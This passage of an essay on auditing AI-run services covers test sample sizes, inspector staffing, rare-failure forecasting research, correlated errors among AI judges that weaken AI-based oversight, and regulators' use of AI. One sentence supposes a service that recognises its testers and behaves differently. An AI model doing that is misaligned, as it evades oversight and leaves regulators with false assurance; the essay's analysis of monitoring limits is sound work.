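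Testers also have to notice the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If testers miss some failures, they need more tests:

tests needed ≈ 3 ÷ (failure rate × chance of noticing a failure)

If testers have a 70 percent chance of noticing a failure, they need about 430 tests instead of 300. With a 50 percent chance, they need 600. If they can't see a failure, no number of tests is enough. Vets face the same problem when they try to show that a herd is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal.

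The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what customers ask. Sending one question 300 times gives an upper limit on the failure rate for that question only. A good service can also fail the standard by chance. If its true failure rate is 0.1 percent, it has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 300 tests. A single failure raises the upper limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, so the regulator would have to run more tests before concluding anything about the service.

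### Staff for 10,000 services

Suppose a regulator is responsible for 10,000 AI-run services and wants to test each one 300 times a year, for a total of 3 million tests. A tester who completes four tests a day, including the notes, can do 880 in a working year of 220 days. The regulator would need about 3,400 testers, more than five times the number of federal OSHA inspectors. The table shows how the number of testers changes with the failure rate the regulator wants to rule out.

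| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests per service | Testers for 10,000 services |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 330 |
| 1% | 300 | 3,409 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 34,091 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 3.4 million |

These figures leave out supervisors, test designers and follow-up tests. They also assume that testers notice every failure. If testers had a 70 percent chance of noticing each one, the 3,409 would become about 4,900.

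Four tests a day suits a long conversation about a mortgage. For short online questions, 20 a day may be realistic, and 680 people would be enough. But results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. If each service changed its model four times a year and the regulator repeated all 300 tests each time, the regulator would need about 13,600 people at four tests a day.

The testers would take time to hire and train. The FDA may need two to three years to fully train a new food or drug inspector, according to GAO's *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety is Getting Harder at FDA* (2026). The vacancy rate among its drug inspectors rose from 9 to 16 percent between November 2021 and June 2024, mainly because of travel, pay, training and workload. If a tenth of the 3,409 testers left each year and their replacements trained for two and a half years, the regulator would employ about 850 trainees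 at any time.

A mystery shopper with a script needs much less training than a drug inspector, but someone who knows the subject, such as medicine or pensions, has to design the scripts and recognise wrong answers. That expertise takes longer to acquire, and AI-run services could change their models several times before the first trainees finished.

### Services that share a model

Many of the 10,000 services may run on the same few models. If they used only 50 combinations of model and instructions, testing each combination 300 times would take 15,000 tests, which 17 people could complete in a year.

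Pooling the results is safe only if the services behave alike. Two companies may use the same model but give it different instructions, connect it to different customer records or update it on different days. The regulator would also have to check that they share a model, because it would probably be relying on what the companies told it.

An average failure rate can also hide a few very bad services. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 services fail every customer and the rest fail none. The average failure rate is 0.5 percent, and testing 300 randomly chosen services once each has a 22 percent chance of missing all 50.

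Running several tests on each service also gives less information than their number suggests, as the repeated measurements in the Danish hospitals did. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (tests per service − 1) × correlation within a service

The correlation is 0 if tests of the same service are no more alike than tests of different ones, and 1 if they always give the same result. One of Stevenson's examples is a survey of whether villagers still use donated cooking stoves. With 75 households per village and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 15.8, so visiting a whole village provides about as much information as visiting five unrelated households. If a regulator split its 300 tests evenly across 30 services, with the same correlation, the design effect would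 be 2.8. The 300 tests would provide about as much information as 107 unrelated tests, and a clean result would put the limit at 2.8 percent instead of 1 percent.

A reasonable compromise is to test each shared system 300 times and every service ten times. This would take 115,000 tests and about 130 people to do them. Ten tests have a 97 percent chance of exposing a service that fails 30 percent of its customers, but only a 40 percent chance if it fails 5 percent. A regulator that chose this plan would accept missing some moderately bad services.

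### Common failures and rare ones

People can detect common failures without AI. If a service fails one customer in ten, 29 tests give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and 330 people could run that many tests on all 10,000 services. Many of the failures that mystery shoppers found in banks, such as missing lists of fees, were more common than this. A regulator should look for such problems even if its sample is too small to detect one-in-a-million disasters.

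Rare failures are much harder to detect. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

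Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran into this problem after training a small open model to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. In 2,000 attempts, both the original and the retrained model typically made no mistakes, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

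They then developed a cheaper method, which reverses part of the training's effect, or more if necessary, until failures become common. They measured the failure rate in this altered model and extrapolated back to the real one. The method needed at most about 1,000 labelled attempts, plus a cheap unlabelled scan, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. It requires the versions of the model from before and after the training, and the probabilities each assigns to every possible next word. A developer has these, as does anyone auditing a model that is free to download, but a mystery shopper does not.

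Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures by estimating the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, even if it usually doesn't. They find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk in 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Most of their experiments relied on the model's internal probabilities. The forecasts also assume that test queries resemble real ones, and a service that recognised its testers would break that assumption.

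Inspectors also miss some harms because they appear only years later or, like the unequal treatment in the housing tests, can't be seen in a single visit. A regulator can look for delayed harm in data that the provider doesn't control, as the California workplace study did with compensation claims, and can use paired tests to look for unequal treatment. Examining the AI system itself may not be the inspectorate's job. England's care regulator, the CQC, says in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that it does not assess or approve specific technologies. It judges whether care is safe and effective, whatever technology the provider uses.

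### AI testers and their shared mistakes

AI testers could conduct the hundreds of thousands of conversations that human testers can't, but if another AI model judges those conversations, the evidence again depends on AI.

A regulator might hope to solve this by asking several models and trusting the majority. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how much this helps. They asked models which of two answers was better and compared the verdicts with trusted ones. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two styles of instruction each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, and the design effect that Stevenson applies to villages also applies here:

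10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Ten judges therefore provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their remaining errors. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. By the same formula, the three provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

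Using a judge from a different company than the service's model may not help much. Among these leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within Google's Gemini family (0.40). Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap in errors more, with a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and an open one. But a mixed panel of 11 was slightly less accurate by majority vote (91.5 percent) than the three leading models (93.3 percent).

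*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. Models used as judges overrated weaker models, especially those made by the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. These studies used benchmark questions, so the correlations could be higher or lower in audits of real services.

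Suppose a service fails 1 percent of its customers and the AI judge detects only 60 percent of those failures. After 300,000 conversations, the regulator would have a very precise estimate of 0.6 percent, and a million more would not correct it. The missed failures would make up about 0.4 percent of all conversations, so people would need to read about 750 randomly chosen conversations that the AI had passed to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

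This is the best argument for AI testers, because checking them takes far fewer people than replacing them. Reading 750 conversations at two minutes each takes 25 hours. Doing that for each of the 10,000 services would take about 140 people working eight-hour days for a year, or about 710 people at ten minutes per conversation. But the human sample limits what the regulator can claim. If the AI judge missed a kind of failure that happened once in 100,000 conversations, the people reading 750 would almost certainly miss it too.

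### Where AI already enters inspection

Regulators are also starting to use AI in their inspections of ordinary, human-run services. In the FDA's pilot of one-day inspections, AI helps select the sites that get the shorter visit. The commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said in May 2026 that "our AI" was identifying the low-risk facilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026). The FDA's press release (2026) doesn't mention AI, but lists criteria such as product type and earlier inspection results. Richardson and Snow (2026), in *One Day at a Time*, note that the agency has not published which AI tools it uses, what data they rely on or what threshold it sets for low risk.

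The FDA had completed about 46 of these visits by late April, and most found nothing that required action. This is weak evidence that the sites were safe. Even if none of the 46 had found a serious problem, the upper limit on the rate of serious problems would be 6.5 percent. An investigator also notices less in one day than in a week. The FDA plans to use data from the visits to improve its risk models, but if short visits miss problems, the models could underestimate the risk at these sites.

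Britain's Food Standards Agency built a tool that predicts which food businesses are most likely to break hygiene rules, so that local authorities could inspect them first. The agency decided not to use it, citing competing priorities among other reasons, according to its *Developing an AI based proof of concept*.

AI could also influence when inspectors arrive. The British government's ten-year health plan proposes an AI warning system that would monitor data in real time and prompt the CQC to send a team quickly when it detects a problem. Pulse's *CQC will use AI to prompt inspection* reports that the magazine asked a chief inspector, Bola Owolabi, whether this would repeat the mistakes of Intelligent Monitoring, the tool that failed to predict hospital ratings. Owolabi replied that the point was to base inspections on insight, whether people or AI produced it. The reply leaves open whether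 the new system will predict better. The system would also let a provider's own data affect when inspectors visit, which is a particular concern if an AI-run service writes those data.

Several inspectorates use AI in their paperwork, with different safeguards. In November 2025, Ofsted, which inspects children's homes in England, was testing a tool that suggests wording for three sections of a report. According to Ofsted's *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, inspectors must enter their judgement before the tool will produce any text, and the AI draft stays on file as a separate version. Anyone reviewing a disputed report could compare it with the AI draft.

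Inspectors at Estyn, the Welsh schools inspectorate, make all the judgements but may use AI to draw initial themes from the evidence they have gathered, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. This gives them more time to talk to pupils and staff. But if the AI summary leaves out one pupil's worrying remark, the inspector may give that remark less weight when reaching a judgement. HM Inspectorate of Probation rules out AI as the "sole or primary" means of analysis behind its conclusions, so AI could still have a secondary role.

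Inspectors could spend the time saved on observation. The CQC's chief inspector for adult social care, Chris Badger, wants inspectors to spend 80 percent of their time observing care and hopes AI will help, according to The Care Home Environment's *CQC to use AI to help cut quality statements*. He counts both virtual and physical visits as observation, but the video inspections in Maricopa County gave inspectors a poorer view.

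AI can also create work for inspectors. Companies that make or test medicines have to reply when inspectors from the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, find a deficiency, and some now use AI to write the reply. *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (MHRA, 2026) describes a reply that ran to more than 90 pages without addressing the deficiencies. Another reply cited guidance that doesn't exist and took over 20 hours to review instead of about four. The MHRA now says it may reject inaccurate or overly long replies and treat the companies that send them as a higher risk when planning inspections.

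People still do the observing during a visit. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, FDA officials said in 2026 that they did not think inspectors could currently rely on AI in real time on site, though they did not rule out AI making regulatory decisions in the future.

### Keeping human observation independent

A regulator can use AI in all these ways and still keep some evidence that doesn't depend on it, by choosing some of its visits at random from the full list of services without using the risk model. If inspectors who can recognise serious problems found none in 300 randomly chosen "low-risk" services, the regulator would have good evidence that fewer than 1 percent of all the services in that group had them. These visits would need to be full inspections, because shorter ones would miss more problems and make the low-risk ratings look more accurate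 than they are.

Random visits need protection from more urgent work. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reported that an FDA official said the agency's focus on risk-based inspections had kept it from making routine visits to plants every two years. A fixed quota, like the one in US law for federal monitoring of nursing home inspections, would make it harder to drop random visits when the risk model flags many other sites.

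Inspectors on site should also record what they saw and reach a judgement before reading an AI summary, and keep their original notes, photographs and recordings. Ofsted's rule covers part of this. A second inspector could then judge some cases from the original evidence, without seeing the AI's text or the first inspector's conclusion. This would show whether AI drafting changed the findings, but not what the first inspector failed to record. To find those omissions, the regulator would still have to send a second team to the site.
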